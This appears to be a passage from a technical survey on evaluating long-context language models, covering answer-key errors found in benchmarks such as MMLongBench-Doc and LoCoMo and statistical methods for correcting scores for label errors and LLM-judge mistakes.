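None of the papers calculated in advance how many samples they needed. The median number of samples was 170, which is enough to detect a very bad judge but not to choose between two good ones. To distinguish a judge that agrees with people 95% of the time from one that agrees 90%, a tester would need about 430 graded replies per judge, if the two judges graded different replies. With enough human grades, a tester can also estimate a judge's errors and correct the scores for those errors.

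When researchers check a model judge against human graders on long inputs, it matters most whether the graders had read the input. The people who checked HELMET's judge compared summaries with reference summaries, so their agreement with the judge shows that it can compare two short texts. *FABLES* used graders who had read the books, and comparing the judges' verdicts with theirs showed that the judges failed to detect false claims.

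## Label errors found after release

People usually discover wrong answer keys in a published test by reading good answers that were marked wrong. Bohnet and colleagues found wrong keys in NarrativeQA this way. *Mnemosyne* (2025) describes another example, in which developers tested a memory system for small devices on LoCoMo, a test about long conversations. The judge model marked the answer "Mechanical Engineering" wrong, although the developers saw a clear argument for it. They read several more rejected answers and concluded that many were as good as the answer key or better.

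Developers have an interest in that conclusion. They also have little reason to read the answers marked correct, so they won't notice when their system matched a wrong key. Larger audits often miss these errors too.

### Two revisions of MMLongBench-Doc

MMLongBench-Doc, published in 2024, contains questions about 135 PDF documents that average 47.5 pages and 21,000 tokens. For about a fifth of the questions, the correct answer is "Not answerable". Two researchers published corrected versions in 2026.

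The first corrections came out in February 2026. In *How to Train Your Long-Context Visual Document Model*, Veselka (2026) adapted a pipeline in which a model searches each page separately for evidence, and used it to find conflicts between the document, the question and the answer key. The pipeline flagged 342 of 1,091 items. After manual review, 251 of these were changed, 16 were removed and 75 were left unchanged.

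These changes affect about a quarter of the test, but far fewer than a quarter of the keys may have been wrong. Some changes only fixed grammar or allowed a second wording of the answer, and Veselka doesn't give a count for each type. The published examples include:

- **Wrong document:** A question about health effects in India and Thailand came with a presentation on digital marketing. Ten questions had this fault.
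- **Typing error:** "How do Amazon recognize least cost?" should have said "lease cost".
- **Wrong "Not answerable":** A question asked what share of people in a survey used the internet more than twice a month. The document gives three figures that add up to 18%.
- **Unclear question:** A question asked for all the sections that discuss the experimental setup, and the key left out the methodology section.

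The second revision followed in August. Zhang (2026), in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, started from questions that one system had answered confidently and scored zero on. This led to 106 corrections among 1,082 items:

| Fault | Items |
|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 26 |
| The question is faulty, for example because it names the wrong year | 19 |
| The question has two reasonable readings | 19 |
| The answer is incomplete | 16 |
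| The key says "Not answerable", but the document has the answer | 14 |
| The test supplies the wrong document | 10 |
| The key gives an answer that the document doesn't support | 2 |

Many of the wrong answers in the key were small slips. Amazon's allowance for returned goods fell from 156 to 62, a change of −60.3%, but the key listed 60.3%. For a table with 15 entries, an annotator recorded 17 because they had counted lines of wrapped text as separate entries. Some annotators had copied a number from the row above or below, a mistake that is hard to notice because the result looks plausible.

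Zhang changed the question in 38 cases. One question asked for a company's "total debt", but the company's accounts list short-term borrowings, long-term debt and leases separately. Adding the phrase "all debt plus all lease liabilities" made it clear that leases should be included, but created doubt about whether to include another $41 million of short-term borrowings mentioned in a note to the accounts. The final version lists the exact lines to add up.

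Questions that asked for a count of something absent from the document were a particular problem, because 14 keys said "0" and 56 said "Not answerable". A model that answered them all the same way could not score well. Zhang now accepts either reply if the place named in the question exists and the thing can be shown to be missing from it, as when a question asks about bicycles in a particular street photograph that has none. A question about a page beyond the end of the document still requires "Not answerable". Only 14 of the 208 "Not answerable" keys qualified for the change. Another had looked suitable in two rounds of review, but a program then found one matching entry.

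Both revisions tend to raise scores. Veselka reports that models generally score higher on the corrected version and that these scores correlate highly with those on the original, so the corrections probably changed models' scores more than their ranking.

The effect of Zhang's corrections is harder to isolate, because the new version also replaces string comparison with a judge model. The old scoring program could reject "1,358,000" because the answer key had "1358000". Zhang gives no scores from before and after the corrections. The 106 items are 9.8% of the test, so correcting them can't have added more than about ten points to any system's score.

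The corrections may also favour the system Zhang used to find them. If that system gave the same wrong answer as the key, the item didn't come up for review, and another system that answers it correctly is still marked wrong.

### Why these audits don't give an error rate

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, and the answer key is wrong on 60 of them. A system gives the same wrong answer as the key on 20 of these and a different answer on the other 40. It also makes 200 mistakes on items with correct keys. An auditor who reads all 240 answers marked wrong will find 40 wrong keys, which is 17% of the answers reviewed and 4% of the test. The true rate is 6%, because the audit skips the 20 items where the system matched the wrong key.

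Zhang says that the overall error rate of MMLongBench-Doc is still unknown and that only a random sample would reveal it. The two revisions also show that the number of faults found depends on the search method. Veselka changed or removed 267 items, so Zhang must have left at least 150 of them alone. Some needed only better grammar, but Veselka's pipeline also checked for faults in items that no system had disputed.

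*MOSAIC* (2026), a test of memory for conversations with images and sound, shows how to estimate an error rate from an audit that concentrates on doubtful items. Its first audit covered 100 items, of which 70 had failed an earlier check. Annotators accepted 55.7% of the answer keys in the failed group and all of them in the passed group, or 69% overall. Failed items were much rarer in the released test, where 740 of the 784 answerable items had passed the check. After reviewing another 100 passed items and weighting each group by its share of the release, *MOSAIC* estimates that 97.8% of the keys are correct.

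The extra sample matters because it covers items nobody had reason to doubt. Annotators rejected 3% of its answer keys, and some of the remaining faults involved counting small details in pictures.

Zhang's revision is also weakest on counting. Zhang didn't finish auditing the questions that ask for a count or a full list, which make up 356 of the 1,071 remaining items. In about 95 cases, a capable system disagreed with the answer key, but Zhang couldn't prove the key wrong and left it unchanged.

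A full check of this test would be feasible. Reading the text of all 134 remaining documents once would take about 150 hours, although many questions also require looking closely at charts and photographs.

### Finding suspect items from many models' results

With results from many models, a tester can look for suspect keys without reading the texts. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each item together. If a key is right, stronger models should match it more often. If it is wrong, they should match it less often, as in this invented four-option example:

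| Item | Weak models matching the key | Average models | Strong models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, right key | 70% | 95% | 99% |
| Hard, right key | 25% | 35% | 75% |
| Wrong key | 25% | 12% | 2% |

The chance that a model matches the key is

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve. The floor c is roughly the chance of matching the answer key by guessing, and the ceiling d is the chance that an extremely strong model matches it.

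Land and Bikel fit this curve to each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. When d is 0, the formula becomes c × (1 − σ(a(θ − b))), which falls as ability rises. They then calculate

Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

where ℓ measures how well each curve explains the results (the average log-likelihood per model). If Δℓ is positive, the falling curve fits better and the item is suspect.

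They applied the method to 114 models and 20,986 items from seven tests. It flagged 874 items, of which 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Among the 200 most suspect items, 95% of those that were not subjective had wrong answer keys. One item asked which of two replies about business etiquette in Japan was better, and the answer key listed the reply stating that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

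These percentages depend on GPT-5.4's judgments, which it made after weighing other strong models' arguments for and against each key. If strong models make the same mistake, GPT-5.4 may make it too and judge a correct key to be wrong. Leaving GPT-5.4's own answers out of the 114 barely changed the ranking of suspect items, but that doesn't rule out errors common to all the models.

Even a 3% fault rate among unflagged items amounts to many faults, because far more items were unflagged than flagged. Land and Bikel fitted curves to 19,164 items, so 3% of the unflagged ones is roughly 550, compared with about 710 faulty items among those flagged. By GPT-5.4's verdicts, the method therefore missed over 40% of the mislabelled or subjective items.

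The seven tests consist of short multiple-choice questions and comparisons between replies, and none has long inputs. Three things could make the method less reliable on a book.

Strong models may all be misled by the same false clue. Suppose the correct key to "Who forged the letter?" is "her son". Weak models guess, while strong ones find the false confession by Pell's sister in chapter 12 and stop there. The results then look as they would if the key were wrong, so the method flags a sound item. Land and Bikel saw what appears to be the same pattern in GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions written by experts, where the method flagged six of 165 items whose keys they assumed to be right. If the key is wrongly "Pell's sister" and every model gives that answer, the item looks easy and nobody checks it.

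Among the 100 most suspect items, the share with wrong answer keys was 98% when the ranking used results from all 114 models, 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven. Each long-input test has results from fewer than 114 models, but ATLAS covers 26 and LongBench Pro covers 46, which may be enough to produce a useful list of suspect items.

Long-input tests also have fewer items. If 3% of the keys in a test of 1,500 items are wrong, that is only 45 keys, so at least 55 of the 100 most suspect items must have correct keys. A reviewer would still do much better with this list than with 100 random items, which would contain about three wrong keys.

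Ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models answered differently from the key is simpler and works nearly as well. Of the top 200 items ranked this way, 91.5% had wrong keys, compared with 95% for the fitted curves.

### Checking that the model received the evidence

Sometimes the answer key is correct for the full document, but the model can't work out the answer because the test supplies only part of the text. In *What the Window Does Not Contain*, Alam (2026) looked for this fault in Probity, a test with 470 items about the filings of companies raising venture capital. A person read each full filing and recorded an answer with a supporting quotation, but the model receives only an excerpt.

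Alam's program searches for each quotation in the filing and then in the excerpt. It found 416 quotations in the filings, confirmed that five were absent, and couldn't check 49. Thirty-four quotations were missing from the excerpts. Three items failed both checks, so 36 failed at least one.

Not all 36 were impossible to answer:

- In 17, the excerpt lacked the necessary evidence.
- In another 17, the answer was an ownership percentage that the model could calculate from numbers in the excerpt. The "quotation" was the annotator's own calculation, so no search could have found it.
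- In the last two, Alam couldn't trace the key to a filing, but the excerpt contained enough to answer.

A tester who deleted everything the program flagged would therefore lose many good arithmetic questions. At first, the program also looked for the filings for 150 items under the wrong names and skipped those items without reporting it, and it wrongly rejected eight quotations that the annotator had joined from separate passages. Alam found these faults by reviewing the rejections, and advises testers to try such a program on items known to be good before acting on its results.

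The same fault can arise in long-input tests when an input exceeds a model's context window and the testing program cuts out the middle, as in ATLAS. A computer can search a million tokens for a quotation in seconds, so a tester can repeat the search for every model and window size.

Finding the quotation doesn't show that the key is right, so Alam also reviewed seven items on which at least eleven of the twelve model configurations gave the same answer and contradicted the key. Alam found no wrong keys, but all seven items were ambiguous and Alam removed them. The same person wrote and reviewed the keys, and Alam points out that this review can't find a wrong key when every model gives the same wrong answer.

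### Tests of conversation memory

The most complete audit of a published answer key is Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026). It reports errors in 99 of 1,540 questions, or 6.4%, so a system that answered everything correctly would score about 93.6%. The key's answer to one question is "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the conversation only calls the car "this beauty" and includes a picture of a red sports car. The model appears in a hidden search term used to find the picture. Another answer gives a Sunday as the date of "last Saturday". In 24 questions, the key attributes a statement to the wrong speaker.

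Penfield Labs has published all 99 errors with the scripts it used. *Ground Truth First* (2026) notes that an open complaint on LoCoMo's project page supports the findings.

Wrong answer keys and grading errors together lower systems' scores considerably. *LazyMem* (2026) tested a memory system on 314 LoCoMo questions. The smaller version scored 68%, so the judge rejected about 100 of its answers. Three annotators attributed only 60 of those rejections to the system. The other 40 or so came from the judge's mistakes or wrong keys. LoCoMo's judge also accepts answers it should reject. When Penfield Labs gave it vague answers that had the right topic but none of the details, it accepted 63% of them.

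Errors like these spread when testers reuse questions. LoCoMo-Plus, a later test, includes all 1,540 questions unchanged. Land and Bikel also found this in short tests, where mistakes from an older set of math problems reappeared in newer sets.

LongMemEval has had less scrutiny. Its makers cleaned up the chat histories in September 2025 "to prevent interference on answer correctness", according to a copy of the project notes on Ecosyste.ms. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) mentions a few user reports of label errors similar to LoCoMo's.

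Chanhnourack (2026), in *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, examined the questions that Grok 4.6 got wrong in two runs of the 500-question version, 24 in the first run and 26 in the second. Eight of these questions had doubtful answer keys, one clearly defective and seven borderline. That is 1.6% of the 500 questions, but nobody has checked the answer keys that Grok matched.

Even eight doubtful answer keys matter when systems' scores are this close. Chanhnourack's best run scored 479 out of 500, one more than a published rival. When the same judge graded the same answers again, it changed three grades and the score fell to 478.

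### Comparing human-written and model-written keys

These audits don't show whether people or models write worse keys, because their error rates measure different things. Zhang corrected 9.8% of MMLongBench-Doc, which people annotated, but that figure includes reworded questions and wrong documents, and the audit started from one system's failures. Penfield Labs found errors in 6.4% of LoCoMo, whose keys come from generated dialogues. It counted only errors that affect scores and reported them for the whole key.

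LongBench v2 and SagaScale make a fairer comparison, because both teams checked a sample of finished questions. Two of 70 human-written questions in LongBench v2 were not fully correct, compared with five of 100 model-written ones in SagaScale. LongBench Pro, where people corrected models' drafts, had a similar error rate, eight in 300. These differences could easily be due to chance. If the true rates were 3% and 5%, a tester would need to check about 1,500 questions of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

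## Correcting scores for wrong labels and wrong grades

A tester who knows how often the answer keys or the judge are wrong can estimate what a model would have scored without those mistakes. The arithmetic is simple, but measuring the error rates is harder on very long inputs because every correction relies on a sample people have checked properly.

### What wrong answer keys do to a score

Suppose a share e of a test's keys is wrong and a model answers a share a of the questions correctly. Where the key is right, the model scores a. Where the key is wrong, a correct reply earns nothing, and a wrong reply earns a point only if it matches the wrong key, which happens with probability m. The expected score is

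observed score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)em

The table shows the result when m is 0.2.

| True accuracy | 2% of keys wrong | 5% wrong | 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.2% | 48.0% | 46.0% |
| 80% | 78.5% | 76.2% | 72.4% |
| 90% | 88.2% | 85.6% | 81.2% |
| 100% | 98.0% | 95.0% | 90.0% |

Wrong answer keys lower strong models' scores the most. If a fraction e of the keys are wrong, a perfect model scores 1 − e. A higher score is a warning sign, because a model can get one only by matching some of the wrong keys or through lenient grading.

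To recover the true accuracy, a tester can turn the formula round:

a = (observed score − em) / (1 − e − em)

If e and m are the same for every model, wrong keys don't change the expected ranking. They only shrink the gaps between scores, so with 5% of keys wrong, a two-point lead becomes 1.9 points.

The formula also assumes that models are as accurate on items with wrong keys as on the others. This is often false for long texts, because whatever misled the person or model that wrote the key can also mislead the model under test. Suppose 5% of keys are wrong. Model A is 90% accurate whether or not the key is right, and it scores 85.6%. Model B is 88% accurate where the keys are right, but where they are wrong it makes the same mistake as the key 60% of the time. B scores 86.6% and ranks above A, although its true accuracy is at most 85.6%.

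Wrong answer keys can completely reverse the ranking of models. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves this for questions with two possible answers when a model writes the keys and every tested model is right wherever that model is right. Suppose a model writes the keys for 100 true-or-false claims and gets 16 wrong. Three better models all get the other 84 claims right, plus 4, 8 and 16 of the claims with wrong keys. Their true scores are 88, 92 and 100, but their observed scores are 96, 92 and 84, because each extra correct answer contradicts a wrong key.

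Real models don't differ so neatly, but the effect is still large. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3 70B's answers, which were 79% correct, as the key for a multiple-choice exam, the ranking of ten leading models changed a great deal. Errors in human labels can cause the same problem. In an experiment in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), researchers gradually removed correctly labelled pictures from image collections, and the models' ranking changed as the share of mislabelled pictures grew.

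### How much an audit can establish

The audit of LongBench Pro found 292 of 300 answer keys fully correct, or 97.3%. Another sample of 300 would probably give a slightly different figure, so a tester should report a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. Wilson's formula works well for rates close to 100%:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

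Here p is the share of keys found correct, n is the number checked, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is 94.8% to 98.6%, so between 1.4% and 5.2% of the keys could be wrong. Because the audit covered a fifth of the test's 1,500 items, the interval for this test is about a tenth narrower.

An audit of 299 randomly chosen items that finds no wrong keys is enough to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of keys are wrong. If exactly 1% were wrong, a random sample of n items would contain no wrong keys with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. An audit that allows for one or two wrong keys has to be larger, and the tester must choose its size before starting.

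| Wrong keys allowed | Items to audit | Reading time at a million tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 16,000 hours |
| 1 | 473 | 25,500 hours |
| 2 | 628 | 33,900 hours |

The smallest of these audits would take one person about 400 working weeks. At the $18 to $30 an hour that NoCha's annotators earned, it would cost $290,000 to $480,000. A test with only 0.5% of its keys wrong could still fail the audit, because 299 items would include at least one wrong key 78% of the time.

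For local questions, checking only the evidence spans would take about ten hours, but it would miss keys that another passage contradicts.

Asking many questions about each text saves reading but makes the audit less informative. Twenty texts with 15 questions each take 1,080 hours to read and provide 300 items, but an auditor who misunderstands one novel may misjudge several of its items. The usual adjustment divides the number of items by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of items per text and r is the correlation between errors on the same text. If r is 0.1, the 300 items are equivalent to 125 independent ones, and finding no wrong keys would show only that the error rate is below about 2.4%. Huang and colleagues make a similar correction to the margins of error in ATLAS when items share a text.

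Testers can estimate accuracy slightly more precisely with the same number of checks by dividing items into groups before sampling. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, grouped GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 exam questions by how confident the model said it was. They simulated human checks on 200 answers. When each group's share of the checks matched its share of the answers, the estimate of accuracy was typically off by 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Giving every group the same number of checks raised the typical error to 4.6 points, because most answers were in a few large groups. The confidence ratings don't have to be accurate for this to work, as long as the checks within each group are random.

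### Correcting for a judge model's mistakes

A judge model can make two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of correct replies that it accepts, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of wrong replies that it rejects. If the model under test has a true accuracy of a, the judge accepts a share p of its replies:

p = a × Se + (1 − a)(1 − Sp)

Solving for a gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

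a = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of replies, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85. The corrected accuracy is then a = (0.80 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.65 / 0.80, or 81.25%. The raw score is slightly too low because the judge wrongly rejects more replies than it wrongly accepts. For a weak model, the raw score is too high. A model that is 30% accurate would score 39% with this judge. The two kinds of mistake cancel out only at a true accuracy of 75%.

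Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, and that adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give this formula for the variance of the corrected score:

[p(1 − p)/n + a² Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − a)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of replies the judge grades, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of correct and wrong replies that people have labelled to measure the judge's accuracy. The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error. With 5,000 judged replies and 100 labelled replies of each kind, the standard error in the example is 2.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 76% to 86%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels, so judging another 5,000 replies would hardly narrow the interval.

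If 81.25% of the replies are correct, people must grade about 533 to find 100 wrong ones. Estimating the share of correct replies from those 533 grades alone would give a standard error of 1.7 points, and using all 533 to correct the judge's 5,000 grades would reduce it only to 1.5.

In simulations by Lee and colleagues, intervals based on a judge's raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. But on real data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, the corrected intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. None of the seven judges tested there would have given a more precise result than using the same number of human labels directly.

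Choi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on short exam questions. They tried 56 pairings of a judge with a tested model, and using the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only six. Even that count ignores the work of finding enough wrong replies. Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but correcting its grades would take four times as many human labels as having people grade the answers directly. Its accuracy is only slightly better than that of accepting every answer, because GPT-5.5 is right about 80% of the time.

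High agreement with people doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with the truth 95% of the time can still score a model five points too high or too low. If it errs in opposite directions for two models, it can reverse their order even when their true scores are almost ten points apart.

### When the judge's error rates change

Measuring a judge's error rates once and applying the same correction to every model saves a lot of labelling, but it works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates for all of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, using Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. A shared correction widened that gap to 33 points, with an uncertainty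 interval that excluded zero.

The correction divides by Se + Sp − 1, where Se is the judge's sensitivity and Sp is its specificity. This value is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. In this experiment it was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the estimated rates. Fiedler therefore recommends publishing a judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, with intervals, and making weaker claims when these rates are low or differ between models.

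Error rates may also change with input length. Suppose the judge from the earlier example has a specificity of 0.85 on short texts and 0.65 on long ones, but a tester measures it only on short texts and uses that figure to correct all the scores. A model that is 81.25% accurate at every length would then get a corrected score of 85.9% on the long texts. The judge's decline would look like an improvement in the model, so testers need to measure the judge at each length they report.

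### Combining many automatic grades with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference uses a small human sample to correct the average of many automatic grades. The tester averages the automatic grades, asks people to grade a random sample of the same model's replies, and adds the average difference between the human and automatic grades:

estimate = average automatic grade + average of (human grade − automatic grade)

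Suppose a judge accepts 80% of 5,000 replies. People check a random 100 of them, changing seven acceptances to rejections and two rejections to acceptances. The average change is (2 − 7) / 100 = −0.05, so the corrected estimate is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. The correction lowers the same raw score here because this judge is more lenient than the one in the earlier example.

The standard error is

√[p(1 − p)/N + v/n]

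where N is the number of automatic grades, n is the number of human checks and v is the variance of the changes. Nine of the 100 grades changed by one point, so v is 0.09 − 0.05² = 0.0875. The standard error is √(0.16/5,000 + 0.0875/100), or about 0.030. If people accepted 75 of the 100 replies, their grades alone would give the same estimate with a standard error of 0.043. A tester would need about 207 human grades to match the precision of the combined method.

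If the judge is poor, the automatic grades can add more noise than information. *PPI++* (2023) therefore chooses how much weight to give them, from none to full. With the best weight, the result is essentially never less precise than human grades alone. Fiedler found it the most dependable of the corrections tested. On the biology questions, it correctly put Gemma ahead, although it estimated the lead at 14.9 points.

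The human-checked replies have to be like those in the test. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference gives wrong estimates if the model was more or less accurate in the human-checked sample than in the test, even when the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose a tester reuses an old sample in which half the replies were correct. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85 would score that sample 5 percentage points too high. Subtracting 5 points from a new raw score of 80% gives 75%, although the true accuracy is 81.25%. The correction based on sensitivity and specificity would still give the right answer, so it suits cases where the judge is stable but the replies vary in quality.

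Dorner and colleagues proved that any such method can at best halve the number of human grades needed if the judge grades correctly no more often than the tested model answers correctly. In their experiments, the saving was usually smaller. It was more than half only when a strong model judged a much weaker one, which the proof allows.

A tester needs about 860 human grades to measure the score of a 90%-accurate model to within two percentage points. A judge no more accurate than the model could reduce that to about 430 at best, which would still take 23,000 hours if each grade required reading a different million-token text. This limit matters most for a judge that has to read the whole input, because its task is about as hard as the tested model's. A judge with a good reference answer has an easier task and can reduce the number of human grades further.

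Testers should also avoid correcting the same mistake twice. If the human graders compare replies with the answer key, these methods remove only grading errors, and the tester still has to correct for errors in the key. If the graders judge replies against the text itself, their grades already account for errors in the key.

### When the human sample is wrong

All these methods assume that the human sample is random and correctly labelled. An audit of 300 of LongBench Pro's 1,500 keys found 292 correct. If those 300 were not chosen at random, the audit shows only that between 292 and 1,492 of the keys are right, since nobody checked the other 1,200.

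A random sample can stop being random if reviewers don't finish it. Suppose they give up on the longest tenth of the items, where 10% of the keys are wrong, and complete the rest, where 2% are wrong. The error rate in the audit would be 2%, but the true rate is 2.8%. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) found that when the chance of a label being missing depends on the answer itself, every method they tried was biased, including using the human labels alone. They also warn against using the same labels to train a model and to correct its predictions, because this makes the confidence intervals too narrow. A tester who adjusts a judge's instructions to fit 100 human grades should therefore collect new grades to measure the judge's errors.

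Human mistakes are harder to correct because reviewers of long texts tend to overlook things. If auditors catch only half of the wrong keys and find eight in 300, the estimated true error rate is 5.3% instead of 2.7%, and the interval widens from 1.4%–5.2% to 2.7%–10.3%. Certifying an error rate below 1% would then take 598 items without a detected error, twice as many as if auditors caught every wrong key.

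The same problem affects grading. Suppose a model is 75% accurate and human graders accept every correct reply, but also accept 30% of the wrong ones because they don't notice what is missing. They will accept 82.5% of the replies. Prediction-powered inference would then estimate the model's accuracy at 82.5%, and more human checks would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong figure.

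If the graders' own sensitivity and specificity are known, the formula for judge errors works for people too. If they are unknown, Choi and colleagues point out that one human grade per reply isn't enough to determine the true accuracy. Correcting a judge against imperfect graders also requires that the judge and the graders make mistakes independently, which is doubtful on long texts. If both miss the seventh death in the novel about Pell, the judge will appear to be correct.

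### What testers can do without a perfect reference

A tester can plant errors to measure how many the auditors catch. For example, the tester removes one item from each of 40 list answers known to be complete and mixes the altered answers into the audit. If the auditors notice 22 of the omissions, they catch about 55%, with an interval of 40% to 69%. An observed error rate of 2.7% would then suggest a true rate of about 4.8%. This estimate is probably still too low, because the tester can remove only items that somebody has already found, and items that everybody misses are harder to notice.

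A tester can use constructed tests to calculate a judge's sensitivity and specificity at a million tokens without anyone reading the text. Those rates may not hold for novels or contracts, but a judge that misses obvious errors in an artificial log is unlikely to be reliable on a real one.

Repeated ratings can also reveal error rates without a reference. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes the best-known method, which Dawid and Skene introduced in 1979. It estimates the true labels and each rater's error rates together from several ratings of the same items. A simple case shows why this is possible. Suppose three raters judge the same keys, each is equally accurate on right and wrong keys, and their mistakes are independent. If raters 1 and 2 have accuracies q₁ and q₂ and agree on a share A₁₂ of the keys, then

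2A₁₂ − 1 = (2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1)

Each pair of raters gives one such equation, so three pairs are enough to find three accuracies. If raters 1 and 2 agree on 86% of the keys, 1 and 3 on 77%, and 2 and 3 on 74%, their accuracies are 95%, 90% and 80%.

Shared mistakes make this calculation unreliable. If raters 1 and 2 overlook the same passages and therefore agree on 95% of the keys, while the other two figures stay the same, the formula gives rater 1 an accuracy slightly above 100%. Adding more models may not help, since they often share errors. It is better to combine raters that work differently, such as a person who has read the book, a model that reads it whole and a program that searches it for every mention of a death.

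When a tester can't measure the judge's error rates precisely, reporting a range is more honest. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of replies, its sensitivity is between 0.90 and 1, and its specificity is between 0.80 and 0.95. The true accuracy could then be anywhere from 75% to 88%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses information about judges' error rates in a statistical estimate. Some decisions don't need an exact score. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small human-labelled set to test whether a model meets a required standard, while allowing for the judge's mistakes. In the example above, a tester could conclude that the model meets a standard of 70%, but not one of 80%.

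Some items have no single right answer. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that human raters can disagree for good reasons, so combining their ratings into one label may hide ambiguity. A tester can calculate the score twice, first counting every defensible answer as right and then accepting only the answer in the key. Zhang found that 19 of the 1,082 questions in MMLongBench-Doc have two reasonable readings, so the two scores would differ by at most 1.8 percentage points on that benchmark.
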